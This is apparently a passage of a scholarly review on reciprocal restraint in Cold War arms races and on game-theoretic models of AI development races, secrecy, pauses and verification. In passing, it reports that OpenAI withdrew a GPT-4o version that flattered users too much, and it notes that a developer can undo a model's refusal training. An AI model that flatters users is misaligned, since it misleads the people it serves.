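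Troop cuts were also hard to see from outside, and the West did not have full figures for Khrushchev's cuts until they were over. In 1960 he announced a further reduction of 1.2 million troops, but he suspended it the next year during the Berlin crisis, as the United States enlarged its own forces.

Evangelista's evidence shows how long a government's preferences can stay private. In 1982 American officials refused to release much of a 1955 memorandum on disarmament written by the secretary of defence, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989. Soviet leaders in 1955 had to infer American preferences from American behaviour.

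### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, while the United States was about to begin one. The United States went ahead with its tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September.

The pause partly succeeded. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to discuss how to detect tests, and in August Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. After two last Soviet tests in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing for almost three years without a signed agreement.

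Large explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect, but small underground ones were hard to tell from earthquakes, so neither side could be sure that the other had stopped testing entirely. The difficulty of detecting preparations for tests was a more serious problem. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. More than fifty tests followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. A series of that size takes months to prepare. The United States answered with an underground test within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

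Schelling used the moratorium as an example of a tacit limit, but its end shows how a state can gain by choosing when to break such a limit. The United States responded quickly, but the Soviet Union kept what it had learned from its head start.

### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In the same speech he spoke in conciliatory terms about the Soviet people and announced talks in Moscow. The Soviet press printed the speech. On 20 June the two countries agreed to set up a direct communications link, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

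The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated these months as an experiment in reducing tension through small reciprocated steps. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere doves. But Kennedy's gesture gave up little, since the United States had ended its last atmospheric series in November 1962. The treaty might well have followed without the speech, because Khrushchev had already agreed to the Moscow talks and the Cuban missile crisis had shaken both leaders the previous October.

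One Soviet response illustrates the problem of visibility. Etzioni lists Khrushchev's statement that the Soviet Union had stopped making strategic bombers as one of the reciprocal steps. In October 1963, American intelligence agencies knew of only one bomber in production, a medium-range one, but had indications that the Soviet Union might still be building some long-range Bears. They could not tell whether Khrushchev's statement was true.

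The cooperation also did not spread far. Both sides kept testing underground, which the treaty allowed, and built hundreds more missiles. In April 1964 they announced parallel cuts in the production of material for nuclear bombs, but each already had a large stockpile.

### A gesture without a reply

On 6 August 1985, forty years after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all nuclear tests and invited the United States to join it. Gorbachev extended the pause several times, but the United States did not reciprocate. It carried out more than twenty tests during the nearly nineteen months before the Soviet Union resumed its own on 26 February 1987.

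The pause lasted long enough, and the Soviet Union gave up enough by not testing, to make it a credible signal. It was also fairly easy to see. From July 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists from a private group run seismometers near its main test site. The Reagan administration objected that the Soviet Union had completed a busy series of tests just before the pause, that nobody could verify a ban well enough, and that the United States had to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The last reason would have applied even with perfect monitoring, so the administration had deadlock preferences on testing.

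Gorbachev followed Osgood's advice to persist even without a response, and gave up nineteen months of tests by doing so. It is uncertain whether he got anything in return. Allowing foreign instruments near a test site may have made it easier to believe that he would accept inspectors under the missile treaty of December 1987. But he made many other concessions in those years, so no one can isolate the effect of this one.

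### The withdrawals of 1991

The fastest and largest exchange came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its land-based short-range nuclear weapons abroad and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships, which affected roughly 2,000 warheads on land and 500 at sea. He also took bombers off alert. Bush called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for a treaty.

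Gorbachev replied eight days later, on 5 October, with comparable cuts to a larger Soviet arsenal and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. He showed none of the caution that Downs and Rocke built into one of the rivals in their simulation. In January 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the commitments.

By then the Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup in August, and both governments urgently wanted to keep its small, portable warheads out of the wrong hands. The weapons had also lost much of their purpose, because the Soviet army was leaving central Europe. Kydd's model implies that a concession of little military value is weak evidence of good intentions, but here neither side needed much evidence. The two governments also made no provision for inspection. Withdrawals from ships and foreign bases were partly visible, but the destruction of warheads in storage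 was not, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

### What five gestures can and cannot show

| First move | What the first mover gave up | How visible it was | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal, May 1955 | Nothing without agreement | A public text | American withdrawal of earlier positions |
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Six months of tests | Large tests easily seen, small ones not | None at first, then a joint pause after talks |
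| American pledge, June 1963 | Few or no planned tests | Easily seen | Treaty in eight weeks |
| Soviet test halt, August 1985 | Nineteen months of tests | Mostly seen | None on testing |
| American withdrawals, September 1991 | About 2,500 warheads of declining value | Partly seen | Similar cuts in eight days |

Whether a rival reciprocated restraint seems to have depended more on what it wanted at the time than on how well it could observe the restraint. The United States could see the Soviet test halt of 1985 quite well and ignored it, while the Soviet Union answered the American withdrawals of 1991 without being able to verify them. This agrees with Downs and Rocke's finding that the value of a gesture depends heavily on the chance of deadlock, but it gives less support to their emphasis on misperception.

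Five cases are too few to establish this, and all are famous. A slowdown that the rival never noticed would not be on the list, so the list cannot show how often small gestures fail because the rival misperceives them. Downs and Rocke thought small gestures were the easiest for a doubtful government to justify. Talks accompanied most of the five cases, and a change of leadership in Moscow preceded three of them, so the effect of the gesture alone is unknown. Churchill's holiday adds a sixth case with the same difficulties.

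Downs and colleagues cite research that does not rely on a handful of gestures. In a 1984 study of bargaining in Soviet-American crises, the political scientist Russell Leng found that tactics based on reciprocity were effective. But a crisis lasts for days or weeks and each side watches the other closely, so reciprocity is much easier there than in a long competition in hidden weapons programmes.

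### Did military budgets react to each other?

Statistical studies of arms spending use every year of a rivalry, not just the memorable ones. Most start from Richardson's equations. The analyst estimates whether a state's spending rises after its rival's does, controlling for the state's own past spending. If the rival's past spending improves the forecast, the analyst counts this as evidence of a reaction.

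Evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union responded to each other's military spending was weaker than the idea of an arms race suggests. In 1977 the political scientist Charles Ostrom compared a model in which American budgets respond to Soviet ones with a model in which each agency adjusts its budget from the previous year. Neither model clearly outperformed the other or a simple extrapolation. In 1981 Stephen Majeski and David Jones tested a dozen rivalries that scholars had called arms races and found that in most, the two sides' spending moved independently.

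Analysts may miss one country's reaction to another's military spending because their data are bad. The Soviet Union published false military budgets, so analysts had to use American estimates. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, although the number of known Soviet weapons had not changed. American officials could react only to what they believed at the time, which may differ from the revised figures. In 1986 Ostrom and Robin Marra used the estimates officials had when they made their decisions, and found that American spending responded to those estimates and to domestic pressures such as public opinion.

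Foresight can also hide a state's reaction to its rival. If the United States correctly expects Soviet spending to rise next year, it can raise its own budget in the same year, and a test for delayed responses will find none. John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in 1988 that the superpowers' spending fitted this pattern, in which each side anticipates the other and only surprises cause a visible change. But two states that ignore each other and follow their own plans can also show no delayed response, so such a test cannot easily distinguish good anticipation from indifference.

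Total spending is also a poor measure of competition in particular weapons. American spending fell by about a third in real terms between the height of the Vietnam War and the mid-1970s, while Soviet spending, by American estimates, kept rising. A statistical model of total budgets would show this as American restraint, yet the United States was competing hard in those years. In *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, a review of Brendan Green's book on nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979, Perkovich (2021) relays Green's finding that Washington used arms control to steer the competition towards technology, where it was strong, while limiting numbers, which it could no longer afford to match.

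Some historians doubt that the two sides were responding to each other much. *Roundtable 13-9* (Wirtz, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) includes the strategist Thomas Mahnken's view that arms racing was more a useful simplification than a reality. Perkovich, who thinks domestic interests drove much of the competition, recounts a joke by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Hecker used to tell his Russian counterparts that his laboratory's real enemy had been the other American one, at Livermore, and they typically answered that it had been the same for them.

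## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a technology race safer

Most of the races in the previous section were about numbers. A navy that fell five battleships behind could build five more, and the main dangers were war and wasted money. In a race to be first with a new technology, the winner may gain most of the benefits, and a developer that rushes may cause an accident that harms everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Later calculations made this look very unlikely, but some physicists still worried about it until the first test in 1945. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, attribute the American decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. Many researchers expect similar pressures in the competition to build advanced AI.

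In Downs and Rocke's account, governments are unsure what their rivals want and how much they are building. In a technology race, by contrast, a government or company may be quite sure that its rival wants to win but not know how close the rival is to succeeding. Researchers disagree about whether knowing this would make the race safer.

### The case for ignorance

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, concluded that teams racing to build the first AI are most dangerous when they know something about their own or each other's abilities. In their model, each team has a fixed capability x, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes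 a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − η if a rival wins safely, where η measures enmity. When η is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when η is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose η is 0.5 and two teams both know that one leads by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, for an average payoff of about 0.3. If it stays behind, its average payoff is half of 0.6, also 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader would have to lower its safety to 0.2, leaving an 80 percent chance of disaster.

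If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), so weak teams take the most risk. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose μ/(2η). These levels also have a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas imply.

| Enmity (η) | Range of capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
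|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row of the table. Openness is safer than secrecy when enmity is moderate and the range of capability is narrow, but secrecy is safer when the range is wide. Under secrecy, a winner that takes risks must be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, a strong leader will also take risks if its rival is close behind.

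Adding competitors usually raises the risk. In the second row, a third team would raise the risk under full information from 42 to 53 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 paper, cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though few of them can have been close to the lead.

These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. A lead of 0.001 is then worth as much as a lead of 1, so a team that is almost level has a strong reason to drop one more precaution. In real research, a team that is slightly ahead may still lose through bad luck.

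### How much a lead is worth

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Capability, safety and enmity have the same meaning as before, but there are now two states, and a state's performance k = x − s determines only its chance of winning:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever the states do. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model. Each state chooses its safety level to make this expected payoff as large as possible:

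$$s_i\,P(i \text{ wins}) + (1-\eta)\,s_j\,P(j \text{ wins})$$

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the same three information conditions. With no information, a state does not know whether its laboratories and money are useful for the new technology. With private information, it knows its own capability, as the Soviet Union did when it developed biological weapons in closed cities. Information is public if both states demonstrate their capabilities, or if neither can keep them secret from the other's spies.

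The next table uses their main example, in which μ is 1.44 and η is 0.9. The private and public risks for m = 4 and m = 7 come from an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, and the others follow from the model's equations. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside its figures, but they fit only the 0.9 that it uses in its chart.)

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.2 wins | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
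|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 69% | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 80% | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| 20 | 98% | 16% | 49% | 55% |

When decisiveness (m) is 1, dropping precautions improves a state's chances of winning so little that neither state does it. Above that level, danger generally rises with m. Public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. Beyond that, public information is more dangerous.

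The differences between secrecy and openness are modest, however. Openness lowers the risk by five percentage points when m is 4 and raises it by about six when m is 20. If the better performer always wins, the risk is about 49 percent under both secrecy and openness with these settings. At least in this example, decisiveness affects the risk much more than what each side knows.

### Why disclosure has opposite effects

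When two states reveal their capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart. The state that is behind then has little to gain from neglecting safety, and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. But they may also discover that they are almost level, which gives both a reason to take risks.

A dead heat is simple enough to work out by hand. If one of two level states lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs, so the gain is mηsε/4. The cost is ε/2, because the state has a one-in-two chance of winning and then faces the extra risk itself. Gain and cost are equal when

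$$s = \frac{2}{m\eta}$$

When η is 0.9, both states choose a safety level of 0.56 if m is 4 but only 0.11 if m is 20. The same method gives the chance of disaster for wider gaps.

| Known gap in capability | m = 4 | m = 7 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 68% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 49% | 54% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4% |

When m is 4, the average risk of disaster under secrecy is 36 percent. Disclosure makes a dead heat somewhat more dangerous than that and a one-sided race much less dangerous, so it lowers the average risk. When m is 20, the risk under secrecy is 49 percent. Disclosure still makes a one-sided race far safer than that, but it makes a dead heat almost certain to end in disaster, and even a gap of 0.5 is no longer wide enough to reassure the leader.

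The decisiveness of a race affects its safety less when states keep their progress secret, because a weak state cannot tell whether its rival is far ahead or just as weak. It keeps taking risks even when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Luck also lets weak, careless states win more often, which partly cancels the safety benefit of a less decisive race.

Ignorance of one's own capability is safest of all, but no government can choose it as a policy, because a state that runs a research programme learns something about its own progress. Governments can at most decide what to reveal, and the model does not cover that decision. It assumes that whatever the states learn about each other is true, and that both know how decisive the race is. Each state chooses its safety level only once, so neither can slow down and wait to see whether the other follows, as Downs and Rocke's states could. Public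 information might be more useful if the model allowed this. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which a laggard stays out of a dangerous race while the leader shares other discoveries with it, but this works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. This is realistic for AI, because developers test and release powerful systems whether or not they are in first place. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its rival shares the benefit of its caution and the rival's carelessness can hurt it anyway. Suppose the better performer always wins and neither state knows its capability. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, the published formula implies that the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent. This is a larger change than any from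 revealing capabilities in the earlier table.

### Evidence from earlier technology races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases, of which the atomic bomb best fits the claim about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Secrecy and spending then grew enormously, and the project went ahead with the first test despite Teller's fears.

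Another explanation is that the United States entered the war in December 1941. Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost. A race with Germany cannot explain those risks, however decisive it was.

Their examples of secrecy and openness are weaker. They argue that the United States built missiles hastily in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed it was behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this. But the Americans kept building long after they discovered that the missile gap favoured them. Their example of a close, open race is the space race after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States failed to launch its own satellite that December and succeeded in January. This shows that a visible rival can speed up a programme, but a failed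 satellite launch is not the kind of shared disaster that the model describes.

South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons, is their example of a close race that secrecy kept calm. But South Africa was far behind the superpowers, so the case shows only that hiding a programme can avoid a reaction. None of these examples measures how much safety a state gave up, so they illustrate the model without testing it.

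### When a laggard gambles

Stafford and colleagues show that whether a wide gap between rivals is safe depends on how hostile they are and how capable the laggard is. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and each can see how much the other knows. In every round, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

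Suppose, to simplify, that a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and an 80 percent chance of losing anyway. If a disaster harms it by 1 and losing harms it by η, its expected harm is η from waiting and 0.1 + 0.8η from deploying. Deploying is therefore the better choice if η is above 0.5.

If the laggard is so far behind that deploying gives it only a 1 percent chance of winning, η has to be above 0.91. The most dangerous laggard is therefore a hostile one that still has a reasonable chance of winning. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, and it could also hope to win later without gambling.

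Stafford and colleagues give conditions under which a gap is more dangerous than a tie. Let w be the chance that an attempt with the least advanced technology ends the race, whether in victory or disaster, and let δ be the risk of disaster from a version one level below the best a state can build. If ηw is no more than 2δ, neither state deploys until the technology is safe. If ηw is somewhat larger, the laggard waits until it catches up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. Above a higher threshold, the laggard gambles by deploying before it catches up, which makes a gap more dangerous.

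The limit of 2δ comes from comparing the benefit of deploying early with the risk. If two level states both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected loss is η/2. A state that deploys the weaker version early has a chance w of ending the race, which reduces its expected loss by wη/2. It also runs a risk δ of a disaster with a loss of 1. Waiting is therefore at least as good as long as wη/2 is no more than δ, or equivalently, wη is no more than 2δ.

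This conclusion differs from Emery-Xu and colleagues' mainly because waiting makes the technology safer in this model. Two rivals who are level can each hope to reach the safe version first, whereas in the other model they gain nothing by waiting. A government deciding whether to be open therefore has to consider what it would reveal. Sharing test results shows a rival where it stands, while sharing research methods helps it catch up. Sharing methods might calm a capable and desperate laggard, or turn a hopeless one into a dangerous competitor.

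Sharing safety research can increase the danger for a similar reason. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with η at 0.3, leader and laggard both deploy their most powerful versions if the chance of disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while the gap lasts. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could make a disaster more likely, because both states would deploy instead of waiting. A larger improvement would avoid this problem if it made even the most powerful version very safe.

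When there is more than one equilibrium, their results describe the one with the lowest risk. Real rivals may fail to coordinate on it, especially if they see each other's progress less clearly than the states in the model do.

### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Two chapters in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) give opposing views of what makes the AI race dangerous. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.

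The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments know that AGI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Governments can count missiles by satellite, but progress in AI consists largely of code, data and private computing centres. They may therefore assume the worst, as Jervis's security dilemma predicts. Kreps proposes shortening this period by developing AGI faster, while sharing enough about test results and computing power for rivals to follow each other's progress. She also expects AGI to help leaders predict how an adversary will react in a crisis, although she accepts that they might trust its mistakes.

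Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the speed of the competition is itself the danger. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outsiders days or weeks to test one. Brundage concedes that better testing procedures explain part of the change, but he doubts they explain all of it, because companies were still releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much.

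In an Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing their research, Emery-Xu and colleagues had cited the leading AI companies as evidence against a race to the bottom, because those companies published their results and still invested heavily in safety. Brundage's evidence does not directly contradict this, since a company can spend more on safety research every year while allowing less time to check each model.

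Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about timing. Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so a faster route could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the uncertain period will be short, and going faster would shorten it only a little.

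Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that start because governments misjudge each other, while much of Brundage's argument concerns accidents and misuse caused by haste. Openness could reduce the first danger and increase the second. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress probably also believe the race is decisive, and in their model openness makes accidents more likely when states believe this. Speed and openness could therefore be a bad combination, even if openness prevented some misunderstandings.

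Openness does not always make war less likely, either. Brundage warns that a state might attack if it believed its rival was about to develop AI that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Accurate information would prevent such an attack if the belief was false, but could provoke one if it was true. The editors of the volume suggest that the dispute depends partly on whether competitors under pressure will be transparent at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is pessimistic, arguing that racing is likely to promote secrecy.

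### How to tell whether the AI race is decisive

A ranking of AI models shows who is ahead, but not how much the lead improves the leader's chance of winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the parameter m measures this effect, and one unit of performance is what a developer gains by abandoning all its precautions. If abandoning them would save an AI company six months, a lead of 0.2 units is about five weeks. If companies with that lead reached the next major advance first 55 percent of the time, m would be about 1. If they did so 98 percent of the time, m would be about 20.

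To estimate decisiveness, researchers would therefore need to know how often the developer in front at one date reached the next advance first, and how much time developers save by testing less. Public test scores could help answer the first question, although companies may keep their best models private. Answering the second requires internal records, such as how long a finished model waited for safety tests and what those tests delayed.

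A small gap between the leading developers could occur whether the race's decisiveness, m, is low or high. Luck might often change the order, in which case m is low. Or the companies might be evenly matched in a race that the slightest advantage will decide, which is the most dangerous case in the model. Frequent changes of leader that had little to do with computing power, staff or earlier results would be better evidence that m is low.

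*Information Hazards in AI Races* suggests that the race is more decisive if developers can reach transformative AI by applying known methods with more computing power, especially if new abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale, and less decisive if they need a new idea. The draft described the gains from more computing power as large and relatively predictable, and Brundage argued in 2025 that there was ample room for further gains from it. Both observations suggest that the race is highly decisive. The risk of theft suggests the opposite, because a stolen model can wipe out a lead overnight. Brundage judged that the leading companies were far from ready to stop skilled state hackers, so he expected other countries to stay close behind the United States.

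Researchers also need to find out how much the loser would lose. If a developer that comes second can use the same technology a few months later, η may be low, and even a decisive race gives it less reason to take risks. In another chapter of the volume, Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or defend itself completely against them. If so, coming second would not leave a nuclear power defenceless. But a company that expected to lose its customers and investors might see second place as ruinous.

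Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state that privately thinks a small lead is worth little may still cut corners on safety because it believes its rival disagrees. Evidence that a small lead is worth little would therefore reduce the danger most if both states saw it and each knew that the other had seen it.

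## Whether governments can restrain AI development without a treaty

The United States and China have signed no treaty that limits AI development. Each could still choose to hold back, and keep doing so only as long as the other did. For that to last, both governments would have to prefer mutual restraint to racing, see enough of each other's work to know whether the other was holding back, and have time to respond if it was not. Researchers disagree about how close the two countries are to meeting these conditions.

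### When self-interest favours a halt

The standard objection to a moratorium is that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in 2025 that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful work.

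In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reply that a selfish state would also stop if it were sufficiently afraid of losing control of the technology. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. A state that races gains 0.15 in capability, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses and wins has no such risk.

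Let L be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let s, the safety of a racing state, be 0.85. The state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

$$C \geq \frac{W L\,(1-e^{-B})}{1-s} - 1, \qquad B = \frac{1-s}{\sigma}$$

and it does better to pause even alongside a racing rival if

$$C \geq \frac{s\,W L\,(e^{B}-1)}{1-s} - 1$$

The parameter σ measures how much luck affects the result, so a small σ means a decisive race. The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ at 0.1.

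| Cost of losing control (C) | Two level states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Between level states, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. In the stag hunt, the more a state fears a catastrophe, the less sure it must be that its rival will pause. When C is 2, a state does better by pausing only if it puts the chance that its rival will pause at 79 percent or more. That threshold falls to 48 percent when C is 3 and to 20 percent when C is 5.

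A lead removes this need for trust. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 will probably win anyway, so for moderate values of C it pauses even if the laggard does not. But the laggard can then raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing, a case Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Subversion ends when C reaches about 3.6, because the laggard then fears its own victory too much to race.

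These results depend on how the model defines a pause. When both sides pause, one still wins the race, with the same odds as before and no danger. Mutual restraint is therefore better for both states than mutual racing at any positive C, which rules out deadlock from the start. A real government might lose something from the delay, such as medical advances, economic growth or a lead that it expects to fade. If it thought this loss outweighed the danger, it would prefer to race even if its rival offered to stop.

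Restraint also depends on how dangerous leaders believe AI development to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived danger is rising. They cite public statements by leading researchers, a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. They also cite Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of this evidence concerns scientists and the Western public, and none of it shows how Chinese leaders weigh the danger.

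### Whether the winner could promise not to abuse its power

A smaller winner's advantage also makes a pause easier to sustain. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. W depends partly on what the loser expects the winner to do. If China's leaders thought their government would survive an American victory, they would have less reason to take risks to prevent one.

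*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could give such reassurance. The proposed restraint applies to how the United States would use powerful AI, so it could continue to develop the technology. Patell and Guest worry that another government might start a preventive war if it expected the United States to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting ability to get its way by any means, and to use it to threaten that government's survival. They doubt that AI can confer such an advantage, but a rival that believed it could might attack anyway.

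In Kydd's model of trust, a peaceful state can prove its intentions by accepting a risk that a greedy state would refuse. Patell and Guest give two reasons why this is harder with powerful AI. First, the change in power could be so large that other countries could no longer punish the United States for breaking a promise. If it keeps its promises while they still can, that reveals little about what it would do afterward. Second, leaders and their aims change. If China is 95 percent sure that the current president will show restraint, and 80 percent sure of each of the next two, it can be only 61 percent sure that all three will.

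The change in power undermines the simplest kind of costly signal, in which a state spends money now to show that it is sincere. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a restrained United States. It is worth 60 to an aggressive one, which gains the same 10 plus 50 from the domination that peace would allow it to achieve. The aggressive state would therefore match any payment the restrained one was willing to make, so the payment would not show which type of state was making it.

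Public promises are somewhat more effective, because breaking one damages a government's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion.

A deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word could change its incentives, provided that the deposit was worth more than the 50 it would gain. Money would make a poor deposit because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Patell and Guest suggest computer chips instead. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. An aggressive United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to strike its rival and the host at once. Patell and Guest acknowledge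 that the United States is very unlikely to accept this arrangement now.

They also propose more modest steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Some of these could backfire. For example, new rules for weapons designed by AI might lead a rival to think the weapons were nearly ready.

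Trying to reassure a rival may be worthwhile because the rival is probably uncertain about several things at once. Suppose that China puts a 30 percent chance on a decisive advantage being possible, a 50 percent chance on the United States getting it first, and a 20 percent chance on the United States then using it to threaten China's survival. The overall danger is then 3 percent. Measures too weak to convince a government that expected the worst might still halve the 20 percent figure, which would cut the overall danger to 1.5 percent. China might also expect to catch up eventually, and the reassurance would then only have to last until it did.

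### Whether each side could see the other stop

To believe that a rival has stopped developing AI, a government has to know what the rival's computers are doing. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2025 that AI's civilian and military uses are too mixed for ordinary arms control. In earlier work on dual-use technologies, they argued that inspectors have to search more closely for violations when military and civilian uses look alike, and that a close search exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is also spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. AI has both characteristics, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security severe.

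Even a complete halt in development might not be visible from outside, because developers use the same chips to serve customers, study safety and train stronger models. A country that stopped only the training would keep its data centres running, and satellite images would not show the difference. Intelligence services might learn more by recruiting insiders or breaking into computers, but neither side could easily show the other what it had found that way.

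Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to verify both that the AI systems it knows about lack dangerous abilities and that no other systems exist. Tests on a known system could help with the first, but a developer that holds the model can easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. To check the second, the rival would need to track large numbers of chips across the whole country.

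Those who think verification is possible usually start with chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the two countries declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and allow training only at audited sites. This avoids having to judge the purpose of every program, but it requires a detailed agreement and extensive access. Without such an agreement, the governments would have to choose a limit that each could check from a distance, as the superpowers did with missile launchers in 1972. The nearest equivalent would be a halt to building large data centres. Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies to this in a different form, because the halt would also restrict hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI.

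### How long a side would have to respond

Imperfect monitoring matters less if a government has a long response window, meaning plenty of time to answer a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* how this window changes while two countries pause.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind when both countries stop improving their AI. If it secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's published or stolen methods. The second source dries up as the follower gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A simplified version of the model gives the time as

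$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}$$

where δ is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and u is the ratio of progress from that source to progress from the follower's own research at the outset. With δ at 0.132 and u at 3.9, T is 12 months.

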